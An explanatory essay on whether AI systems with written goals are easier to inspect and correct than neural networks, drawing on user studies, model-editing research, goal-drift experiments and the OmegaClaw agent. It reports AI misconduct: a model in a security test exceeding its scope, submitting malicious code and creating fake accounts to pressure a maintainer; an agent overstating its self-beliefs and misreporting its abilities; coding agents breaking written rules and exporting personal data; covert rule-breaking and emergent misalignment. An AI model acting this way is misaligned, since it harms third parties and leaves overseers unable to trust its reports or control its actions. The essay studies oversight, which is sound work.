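In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. The participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model that multiplied each feature of an apartment by a fixed number and added up the results. Some had a model with two features, others one with eight. Some could see the multipliers, while others saw only the predicted price. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions,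 so any difference in performance came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants also had to guess what the model would predict. People who could see the workings of the two-feature model guessed best. That model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, which a person can learn in a few rounds. People who could see all eight multipliers guessed worst, and would have done better if the multipliers had been hidden.

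The last apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, was chosen to make the model err. The model didn't account for this odd combination and added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. People who could see the multipliers stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, even though the cause of the error was on their screens.

| Experiment | Participants | What the researchers changed | Effect of seeing the workings on correcting the error |
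|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Worse |
| 3 | 1,000 | People first priced every apartment without the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning about the odd combination | Worse without the warning, no clear difference with it |

The fourth experiment suggests that the multipliers distracted people from the apartment. Once a message drew their attention to the bathrooms, seeing the workings neither helped nor hurt.

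Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed the test by reading the model. They saw its large multiplier for bathrooms and worked out which apartments it would overprice. They say this would have been harder with a black box. So reading the internals helped people looking for a fault but hindered people trying to price an apartment. An engineer auditing a robot is like the researchers, but an owner who glances at its goals while cooking dinner is more like the participants. The model had no goals and never learned anything, but if its eight numbers were too many for a layperson, the contents of a NARS memory would probably be too many as well, unless a tool selected the relevant ones.

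### What people like and what they get right

Most studies of explanations that cite goals and beliefs have asked people which ones they prefer. Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2010) asked 20 trainees which of four kinds they found most useful. Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, described a phone assistant that buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. Including the reason for choosing one option over another, such as the bus being quickest, multiplied the odds that people would prefer an explanation by about 11, while including the agent's goal multiplied them by only 1.7.

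A goal on its own did even worse in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, a study of a kitchen robot by Wang (not the designer of NARS), Calandra and Klös (2025). In one scenario, a user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, and it goes to the dishwasher first. The 33 participants rated explanations for surprises like this from 1 to 5. Explanations that named only the high-level goal averaged 1.59, and those that gave the circumstances behind the decision averaged 4.38. This makes sense because the user already knows the goal but doesn't know, for example, that the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full.

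*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compared full explanations with shorter ones that answer the question "why did you do this instead of that?" Suppose an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. A full explanation lists six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out of her office. If someone asks why the agent didn't borrow a colleague's card, only two of the six matter: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

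In the experiment, 104 people read about a pancake robot and a rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. People preferred the short explanations in two scenarios and the full ones in two others. One short explanation failed because it was based on a wrong guess about what people wanted to know. It gave the reason the robot had not tossed the pancake in the air, but left out that the pancake was ready to turn. Yet people who read short explanations trusted both systems more than people who read full ones did. In two scenarios, people who read a full explanation were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. Since both systems were behaving well, the experiment can't show whether the explanations would have helped people catch a mistake.

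In an earlier experiment, Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork*, had 16 people deliver coloured blocks together with a software agent. In one round the agent announced only its actions ("I am going to Room C2"), and in the other it added its goal ("to deliver a light green block"). People rated their understanding of what the agent was doing at 6.1 out of 7 when it stated its goals and 5.1 when it didn't. But the teams were no faster with the goals, taking 596 seconds with them and 593 without. The task may have been too easy for the goals to matter, since people could usually work them out from what the agent did.

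People can also feel that they understand a learned agent when they don't. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to play the video game Ms. Pacman with four goals, including losing lives as fast as possible. They then gave 100 people an explanation of an agent's behaviour and asked which goal the agent had.

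| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Forecast of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% |
| Description of its next move | 28.7% |
| Picture of the parts of the screen that most influenced its next move | 22.5% |
| Guessing at random | 25% |

How well people thought they understood an explanation did not correlate with how often they were right. This is good evidence that systems with written goals are easier to inspect when the task is only to read the goal. If the agent had stored "lose lives" as an accurately labelled item, people could have looked it up, and nearly all would have been right.

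### Finding faults with a trace

Tracing has better experimental support, although the experiments were on ordinary programs and language-model agents. Ko and Myers built a tool that lets a programmer ask why a Java program produced a certain output, then works backwards to the causes. People who used it to investigate two real bug reports succeeded about three times as often as people with a standard debugger, and were about twice as fast. People could use the traces that NARS and AERA produce to answer the same kind of question.

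Even with a complete record, people can miss errors. Hutter and Pradel (2026), in *AgentStepper*, studied agents in which an ordinary program passes messages between a language model and software tools. They gave some of their twelve participants the raw logs and others a debugger that arranged each run as a conversation, with a one-sentence summary of every message. The debugger raised the success rate at finding bugs from 17% to 60%. Scores on questions about what the agent had done rose only from 64% to 67%. The bugs were in the program around the language model, so the study doesn't show that people could find a fault in the model's weights.

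Choosing what to look at also seems to help people find faults. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that people found faults in a learned agent more successfully when they could request videos of particular situations than when they watched a fixed selection of highlights. By contrast, *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025) reports that many participants found an agent's debugging information hard to interpret, and some misunderstood how the agent made decisions.

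None of these experiments used OpenCog, NARS, LIDA or MicroPsi, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether people find more faults in those systems by reading their memories. The designers' claim about catching errors therefore rests on analogy with other systems. The closest analogies suggest that people are more likely to catch errors this way when they are trained and have a good tool and a specific question.

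### Deleting a goal that has descendants

Someone who finds a fault still has to correct it. Suppose an owner tells the kitchen robot to keep the dog out of the kitchen. A week later she discovers that the robot has been driving at the dog to scare it away, and she deletes the goal. By then the robot has derived other goals from it, learned from its successes, and started paying close attention to the dog.

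| What is still in memory | What happens if the owner leaves it | What record would help |
|---|---|---|
| Derived goal: "dog's bowl in the hall" | The robot keeps moving the bowl | The goal and belief it came from |
| Derived goal: "kitchen door shut", which also keeps the heat in | The robot keeps shutting the door, now for one reason instead of two | How much support each parent goal gave |
| Learned rule: driving at the dog makes it leave | Any later goal that needs the dog to move can trigger the rule | Which goal the robot was pursuing when it learned the rule |
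| High importance values for the dog and the doorway | The robot keeps watching for the dog | What raised each value, and when |
| Belief: a dog in the kitchen leads to a dirty floor | The robot derives the deleted goal again from "kitchen floor clean" | An alert when the system derives a goal that someone has deleted |

Deleting everything whose evidence record includes the dog goal's serial number could remove too little or too much. It could miss some items because NARS limits the length of each record and may have dropped that number. It could also remove desires that other goals support. Suppose the dog goal and a heating goal each gave "kitchen door shut" a frequency of 0.90 and a confidence of 0.73. When NARS merges them, the confidence rises to 0.84. The owner wants to remove the dog goal's share and return to 0.73, but she can't tell from the merged number what went into it. If she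 deletes the whole item, the robot stops keeping the heat in. The OpenNARS 3.1.0 design would make it easier to remove only the dog goal's share, because it stores desires separately when they rest on different evidence.

Deleting the learned rule wouldn't help for long, because the robot could relearn it, just as it could relearn the earlier belief about breaking doors. The owner would do better to add a strong goal of not frightening the dog. Similarly, in the last row of the table, she needs to add a goal of allowing the dog into the kitchen. Otherwise, the robot's goal of keeping the floor clean can bring back what she deleted, this time without anyone having asked for it.

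Even an agent that doesn't learn can keep a subgoal after its main goal is deleted. In the experiment by Harbers and colleagues, the block-delivering agent followed a rule for choosing its next job. If it had the goal of delivering the whole sequence, was free, and knew of a suitable block, it adopted the goal of delivering that block and added the belief that it was doing so. If someone then deleted the main goal, the rule would not apply again, but it would not remove the subgoal or the belief either, so the agent could still deliver one more block. A programmer could prevent this with a clean-up rule, because the agent adopts subgoals through a few known rules. In NARS, by contrast, any belief may lead to a new goal.

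Software that keeps the necessary records exists for hand-written agents. *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that logs changes to an agent's beliefs, plans, goals and intentions and links events to their causes. It answers questions about why something happened, but the owner needs a list of everything that the dog goal caused. A program could produce that list by following the links forwards. However, one version of the prototype explains each event by the closest related event that caused it, so it might list only one of the two parents of "kitchen door shut". Recording need not disturb the agent. Koeman (2019), in *Tools for Developing Cognitive Agents*, stored whole runs so programmers could step backwards through them, and found that the same tests passed and failed with recording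 as without it.

The owner could avoid the search by restoring a backup from before she entered the goal, but the robot would lose everything else it had learned that week. Replaying the week's input without the goal wouldn't recover that learning exactly, because the camera footage would still show a dog that had learned to stay away.

### Three ways to correct a neural network

If the robot ran on a neural network, its developers would have no explicit goal to delete. They could instead train the network further, edit a particular fact in its weights, or change its internal activity while it runs.

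Further training adjusts the weights using examples of better conduct, without anyone having to find where the bad conduct is stored. In 2025, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained o3 to reason about written rules against deception. In a varied set of tests, its rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules, fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of the improvement came from the trained model recognising more often that it was being tested, so the benefit in ordinary use may be smaller.

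The effects of training can also spread further than developers intend. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that after they trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time on selected questions unrelated to code. The original model almost never did. A team at OpenAI later found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse this kind of damage.

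Fact editing aims for a much smaller change. A well-known method, which Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022, treats one layer of the network as a table that turns a subject into information about it. Let the list of numbers $k$ stand for the Eiffel Tower, and let $W$ be the layer's weights, so that $Wk$ encodes "in Paris". To move the tower to Rome, the editor needs new weights $W'$ for which $W'k = v$, where $v$ encodes "in Rome". The simplest solution is

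$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

The same formula explains the side effects. For another subject $m$, the output changes by $(v - Wk)$ multiplied by $k^{\top}m / k^{\top}k$, which measures how much the two subjects overlap. If the Louvre has an overlap of 0.3 with the Eiffel Tower, its output shifts towards Rome by 30% as much as the Eiffel Tower's. Meng and colleagues used a more careful version that accounts for many other subjects, which reduces the side effects but doesn't remove them.

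Such edits are less reliable than early tests suggested. Wanli Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that the usual tests gave the models hints about the right answer. Under more realistic conditions, the average success rate was 38.5% instead of about 96%, and the methods failed badly after a thousand edits in a row. Roi Cohen and colleagues found in 2023 that edits often fail to carry over to related facts. For example, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still direct visitors to the Paris metro. Similarly, deleting the kitchen robot's dog goal doesn't remove what the robot concluded from it.

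The third method, steering, leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers compare the network's activity on two sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and take the average difference as a direction. They then add a multiple of that direction to the activity every time the model runs. Andy Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that this could work very well for one behavior, refusal. In 13 open chat models, removing a single direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, with little effect on their other abilities.

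Steering is less dependable for other purposes. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared many methods on a large set of concepts and found that asking for the change in the prompt worked better than any of them. The same year, Runjin Chen and colleagues reduced traits such as flattery by steering against them, but strong steering also lowered the models' scores on a test of general knowledge. In the AuditBench experiments, the investigator succeeded less often when using changes meant to make models more honest than when using ordinary conversation.

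### Small changes and broad ones

A small change to one stored item is easier to make and check in a system with written goals. The owner can lower the robot's belief that a dog leads to a dirty floor from 0.9 to 0.1, then confirm that the new number is stored and every other entry is unchanged. Fact editing in neural networks doesn't allow that kind of check, and its success rate under realistic conditions is poor. But the advantage of written goals here applies only to the stored item. Nobody has measured how often an edit in NARS or OpenCog produces the intended behaviour, and the dog goal shows how an edit could fail to do so.

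The evidence favours neural networks when someone wants to change behaviour in many situations at once. If the owner wants the robot to be gentler with all animals, developers can train a network on examples of gentleness without finding every habit that conflicts with it. The results for o3 suggest that this can work even in situations that the training didn't cover. In a cognitive architecture, the owner could add one goal about animals with a high weight, which should change every decision in which the system compares its goals, such as those that follow Mikeda and Goertzel's scoring formula. Skills and fast reactions that bypass the comparison would stay the same until the owner found and changed them or the robot unlearned them.

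Developers who use the broader method can't list what else it has changed. They have to test the retrained network on situations they think of, and Betley and colleagues' model would have passed any test that checked only whether its code worked. The owner of the kitchen robot could at least compare its memory before and after her edit, line by line, but she would have to see how it behaved around the next animal to know whether the edit had been enough.

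## Agents that join a language model to written goals

Many recent agents combine a learned network with explicit goals. A language model chooses their words and actions, while their goals, memories and rules are stored outside the model as text or as items in a graph. People can read and edit these items much as they could in NARS. But NARS uses fixed rules of inference to turn a stored goal into an action, whereas these agents use a neural network, so editing a goal changes their behaviour only if the network responds to the edit.

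### OmegaClaw

OmegaClaw is the Hyperon project's version of this design. Patrick Hammer wrote the first version in 2026, after Goertzel suggested reworking OpenClaw, an agent program that runs a language model in a loop. The developers' guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* explains that the loop receives messages, selects skills and acts. It has three tiers of memory (working memory, long-term memory and Hyperon's knowledge graph) and passes reasoning to two logic engines. The loop is about 200 lines long, and the guide calls it "fully inspectable". A reader can inspect every line, but the code calls a language model, and reading the code doesn't show what the model will answer.

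The first OmegaClaw agents also lacked a sophisticated goal system, which Goertzel told the interviewer Liron Shapira, in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he expected to add by the end of the summer. People could read the agents' memory and code. Goertzel said that an agent sometimes misunderstood what a user wanted and did the wrong thing, and occasionally rewrote its own code so badly that it stopped working. The team now has agents test changes on a clone first. This should catch a change that disables an agent, but it could miss one that leaves the agent running but behaving worse.

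Goertzel's impression from talking to the agent is that its symbolic memory makes the difference, because the agent remembers what it did and why. A fair test would give the same language model the same tasks with and without the memory. He proposes such comparisons in a later post, *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*. To test three new mechanisms, for example, a team would run eight versions of the agent, one for each possible combination, from none to all three. A module that was very active but had no measurable effect would not count as progress. The post reports no results from these comparisons.

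### Seven beliefs about itself

The best-known OmegaClaw agent, Max Botnick, runs on SingularityNET's internal chat server. In one session, according to Goertzel, Hammer asked Max to audit its beliefs about itself. Max recorded seven of them in readable form and found nothing wrong. A colleague named Kevin then challenged them, and five turned out to be overstated.

Goertzel doesn't list the beliefs, but an example can illustrate his explanation. Suppose the kitchen robot has stored "I finish nine of every ten jobs I accept", and another part of its memory holds a list of abandoned jobs that contradicts this. Each part looks fine by itself, so the robot can audit both sincerely and still miss the contradiction if it never compares them.

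The account contains two versions of what Kevin caught. In the first, all five inflated beliefs were discovered only because of his challenge. In the second, later in the same conversation, Max reports that Kevin caught two of the seven beliefs and calculates a detection rate of 2/7, or about 0.286. This version doesn't explain how the other three inflated beliefs were found. The denominator is also wrong, because two of the seven beliefs had no defect to detect. The share of defects Kevin exposed would be 2/5, or 0.4, in the second version and 5/5 in the first.

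Both versions draw on Max's own messages about its past, and the audit had shown such statements to be unreliable. Max also told Goertzel that it could not open Google Drive links, then opened one after he pushed back.

The title of the post says that Max reprogrammed itself as a result of the conversation. But when Goertzel asked a few days later, Max replied that it had built pieces of an audit system that were not running in its continuous loop, because the scheduler for them was "validated but dormant". Max had also matched names in Goertzel's mathematics, such as "AuditTask", to parts of its own code. Goertzel sees this as a system connecting abstract symbols to its own workings, though by McDermott's renaming test it has yet to be shown that the part called "AuditTask" audits anything.

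All of this is one developer's anecdote about his own agent, so it can't show how often such agents misdescribe themselves. In this case, writing the beliefs down gave Kevin something to challenge but did not help Max notice that they were false, though people tend to expect both benefits from readable beliefs.

### A bound on hidden dishonesty

Goertzel had used several language models to write a mathematical paper on when honesty is the best policy for an agent that can modify itself. Max objected that the paper assumed the agent could detect its own dishonesty. Goertzel agreed and added a theorem, which limits how much dishonesty can remain:

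$$H \le \frac{\varepsilon + K + 2\lambda\zeta}{\lambda\theta - B}$$

| Symbol | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| $H$ | The total dishonesty in the agent, including contradictions between parts of its memory that it never compares |
| $\theta$ | The share of hidden defects that scheduled audits expose |
| $\zeta$ | Audit noise, or how far an audit's measurement can be off |
| $K$ | The extra cost of running the audits |
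| $B$ | The cost of an honest repair, for each unit of dishonesty |
| $\lambda$ | The penalty for each unit of dishonesty that an audit finds |
| $\varepsilon$ | Not defined in Goertzel's post; probably how far the agent's choice may fall short of the best one |

One way to reach the formula is to imagine an agent that compares the cost of leaving its defects alone with the cost of repairing them. If it leaves them, the audits find at least $\theta H - \zeta$, so it pays a penalty of at least $\lambda(\theta H - \zeta)$. If it repairs them, it pays at most $BH$ for the repairs and $K$ for the audits. Noise may still make its clean memory look dishonest, which costs up to $\lambda\zeta$ more. An agent that picks the cheaper option, give or take $\varepsilon$, will therefore leave the defects alone only if

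$$\lambda(\theta H - \zeta) \le BH + K + \lambda\zeta + \varepsilon$$

Collecting the terms with $H$ on the left gives $H(\lambda\theta - B) \le \varepsilon + K + 2\lambda\zeta$, and dividing by $\lambda\theta - B$ gives the bound. This step is valid only if $\lambda\theta > B$, so the expected penalty has to exceed the cost of repair. The noise term has a factor of 2 because noise can hide real defects and also suggest defects that aren't there.

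If $\theta$ is zero, the penalty term is zero and the left side becomes $-BH$. This is never above the right side, so the condition holds for any amount of dishonesty. Increasing $\lambda$ changes nothing, because the agent is never penalized for a defect that no audit finds. The next table uses invented values ($\varepsilon = K = 0.1$, $\zeta = 0.01$, $B = 1$) to show the most dishonesty that could remain.

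| Penalty $\lambda$ | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 0.2$ | $\theta = 0.4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No limit | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| 100 | No limit | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | No limit | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Once the penalty is high, raising it further hardly helps, because the limit approaches $2\zeta/\theta$. Doubling the share of defects that audits expose still halves the limit.

Max asked whether $\theta$ could grow over time, and Goertzel agreed that it could if each round of audits compared more parts of the memory. If every round repaired a fifth of the remaining defects and no new ones appeared, about 11% would be left after ten rounds. But the audits would have to start on a schedule, at random or from outside the agent, because an audit that starts only when the agent notices a contradiction will miss the ones it can't notice. Max already had a scheduled check, but it compared stored memories with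 records of the same events and did not look for conflicts between contexts.

The bound is hard to apply because nobody can count the defects that every audit has missed. Engineers could estimate $\theta$ by planting false beliefs and counting how many an audit exposes, much as Sheshadri and colleagues planted hidden behaviours, but real defects might be harder to find than planted ones. The formula also describes an agent that weighs these penalties when choosing. But in OmegaClaw a language model makes many of the choices, and writing a penalty into the system doesn't guarantee that it will affect the model's choices.

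### Whether a language model keeps to its written goal

Developers usually give a language-model agent its goal in a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the conversation. Anyone with access can read the prompt, and the network processes it at every step. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured how much this written goal governs what the agent does.

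The agents managed a simulated share portfolio with a written goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in it. They then received news articles and emails from stakeholders that pressed for the opposite goal, in this case profit, without ordering them to change. The drift score is the share of the budget that went into companies that fit the written goal without this pressure, minus the share with it. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score would be 0.2.

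When the prompt only stated the goal, four models from 2024 scored between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if it was profit. Adding that this was the agent's "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly in every case. So the written goal influenced these agents, but how much depended on its wording.

In a harder test, the agents were told to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this almost perfectly even after 64 rounds of trading, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. Agents were more likely to keep unsuitable shares than to buy new ones. Arike and colleagues suspect that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier actions, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

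Newer models resist simple pressure much better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the trading simulation with models from 2025 and found essentially no drift over 30 rounds. But when the same models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had already drifted, several drifted too. An agent like OmegaClaw, which keeps a long record of its past, might have the same problem if its owner switched to a better language model, because the new model would read the old one's history.

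Menon and colleagues also tested something close to editing a stored goal. After an agent had spent 15 rounds maximising profit, they changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions and left the rest of its history alone. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, though the version of Sonnet that reasons before it answers usually did. An auditor reading the prompt of an agent that failed to switch would have seen a clear, current goal that the agent was not pursuing. None of the models was told about the change, so some may have treated their own history as the better guide to what people wanted.

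In another test, the agents had to recognise when a temporary goal had ended. Most did and put new money into the right shares, but many failed to sell the old ones after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The kitchen robot had a similar problem when its owner deleted the dog goal but the goals derived from it remained.

Learned preferences can also override a written rule. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026), programming agents carried out 12 tasks under a rule stored in a file called AGENTS.md. In one experiment the rule was to save time by not rechecking users' credentials, while comments in the program gave arguments for security. By the ninth task, GPT-5 mini broke the rule in all ten runs. It rarely broke the rule when the rule favoured security and the comments favoured saving time. Someone reading the file could therefore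 have predicted the agent's behaviour well only when the rule agreed with what the model had learned to value.

Many owners would be glad that their agent preferred security, but Saebo and colleagues point out that anyone who can add comments to a program could use such preferences to steer the agent away from its instructions. One of the three models, Grok Code Fast 1, also exported personal data when comments argued that this would be useful. The programs were small, and the rules were somewhat artificial so that violations would be easy to detect.

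Training can make a model keep to its goals more reliably without adding a store of written goals. Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, trained an open model on 363 office tasks. In the runs they compared, the trained model was better at respecting the whole task's requirements while working on one part. In their hypothetical example of a failure, an agent closes a budget gap by cancelling cheap software that another tool depends on. The improvement carried over to programming. They had no overall measure of this ability, so the evidence comes from comparing individual runs.

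### An attack that the model called harmful

A written belief may have as little control over a language model as a written goal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found evidence of this after a security test in July 2026. It had asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted.

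The institute then replayed the situation in simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation and gave invalid justifications for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Mythos 5 did this more than other models, but similar results appeared in models from several companies.

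The direct question and the attack came in different contexts, so the answer doesn't prove that the model was representing the harm while it attacked. As in Max's audit, a correct statement in one context did not affect what happened in another. Mythos 5 also had no store of goals and beliefs like OmegaClaw's, so the replays test only the language-model part of such a combined system.

Written beliefs are still harder to use in proofs about these agents. Dennis and colleagues could prove that a BDI agent never chooses an action it believes to be unsafe, because a known program connects the agent's beliefs to its choices. If a language model chooses the actions instead, the agent's memory could contain the true entry "this would harm a real person", and an auditor could read it, but the model might attack anyway. To prove that it wouldn't, engineers would have to prove something about the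 model's neural network.

### Checks that don't rely on the agent

Defenders of written records can accept all of this and reply that someone or something other than the agent can use them. Kevin found inflated beliefs that Max's audit had missed, and a program could do some of Kevin's work. If the kitchen robot has recorded that it finishes nine jobs in ten, but a log shows that it finished 22 of its last 40, the program can report the error without querying the robot. With a language model alone, someone would first have to get the model to state a belief, and its answer might depend on the question.

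Goertzel's later plans for OmegaClaw rely on this kind of separation. The agent would store its goals, plans, evidence and predictions in Context Frames, outside the language model's context. Before an important action, it could record what it expected to happen, and the environment would return an authenticated receipt of what did happen. In one proposed test environment, a fixed program would decide what the agent is allowed to do. Learned components could speed up the program's reviews but could never gain new permissions. Goertzel says his team is building the system and testing preliminary versions.

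In a case like the AISI incident, an agent might record the prediction "this message will reach a simulated account". A receipt from a public website would show that the prediction was wrong, but only after the agent had sent the message. A fixed list of permitted addresses would have blocked the message, no matter how convincing the agent's reasons for thinking the target was simulated. Like the fixed program that slowed the kitchen robot's arm, the list doesn't need written goals, but comparing predictions with receipts requires a written record.

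That comparison is reliable only if the record is accurate and complete. An agent that can rewrite its own code, as OmegaClaw can, might also change or switch off its log, so engineers would have to keep the log and the program that checks it where the agent can't edit them. They would also have to test the agent again after an outside check finds and corrects a false belief in its memory, because the language model may keep behaving the same way, as some of the trading agents did after their written goal had changed.
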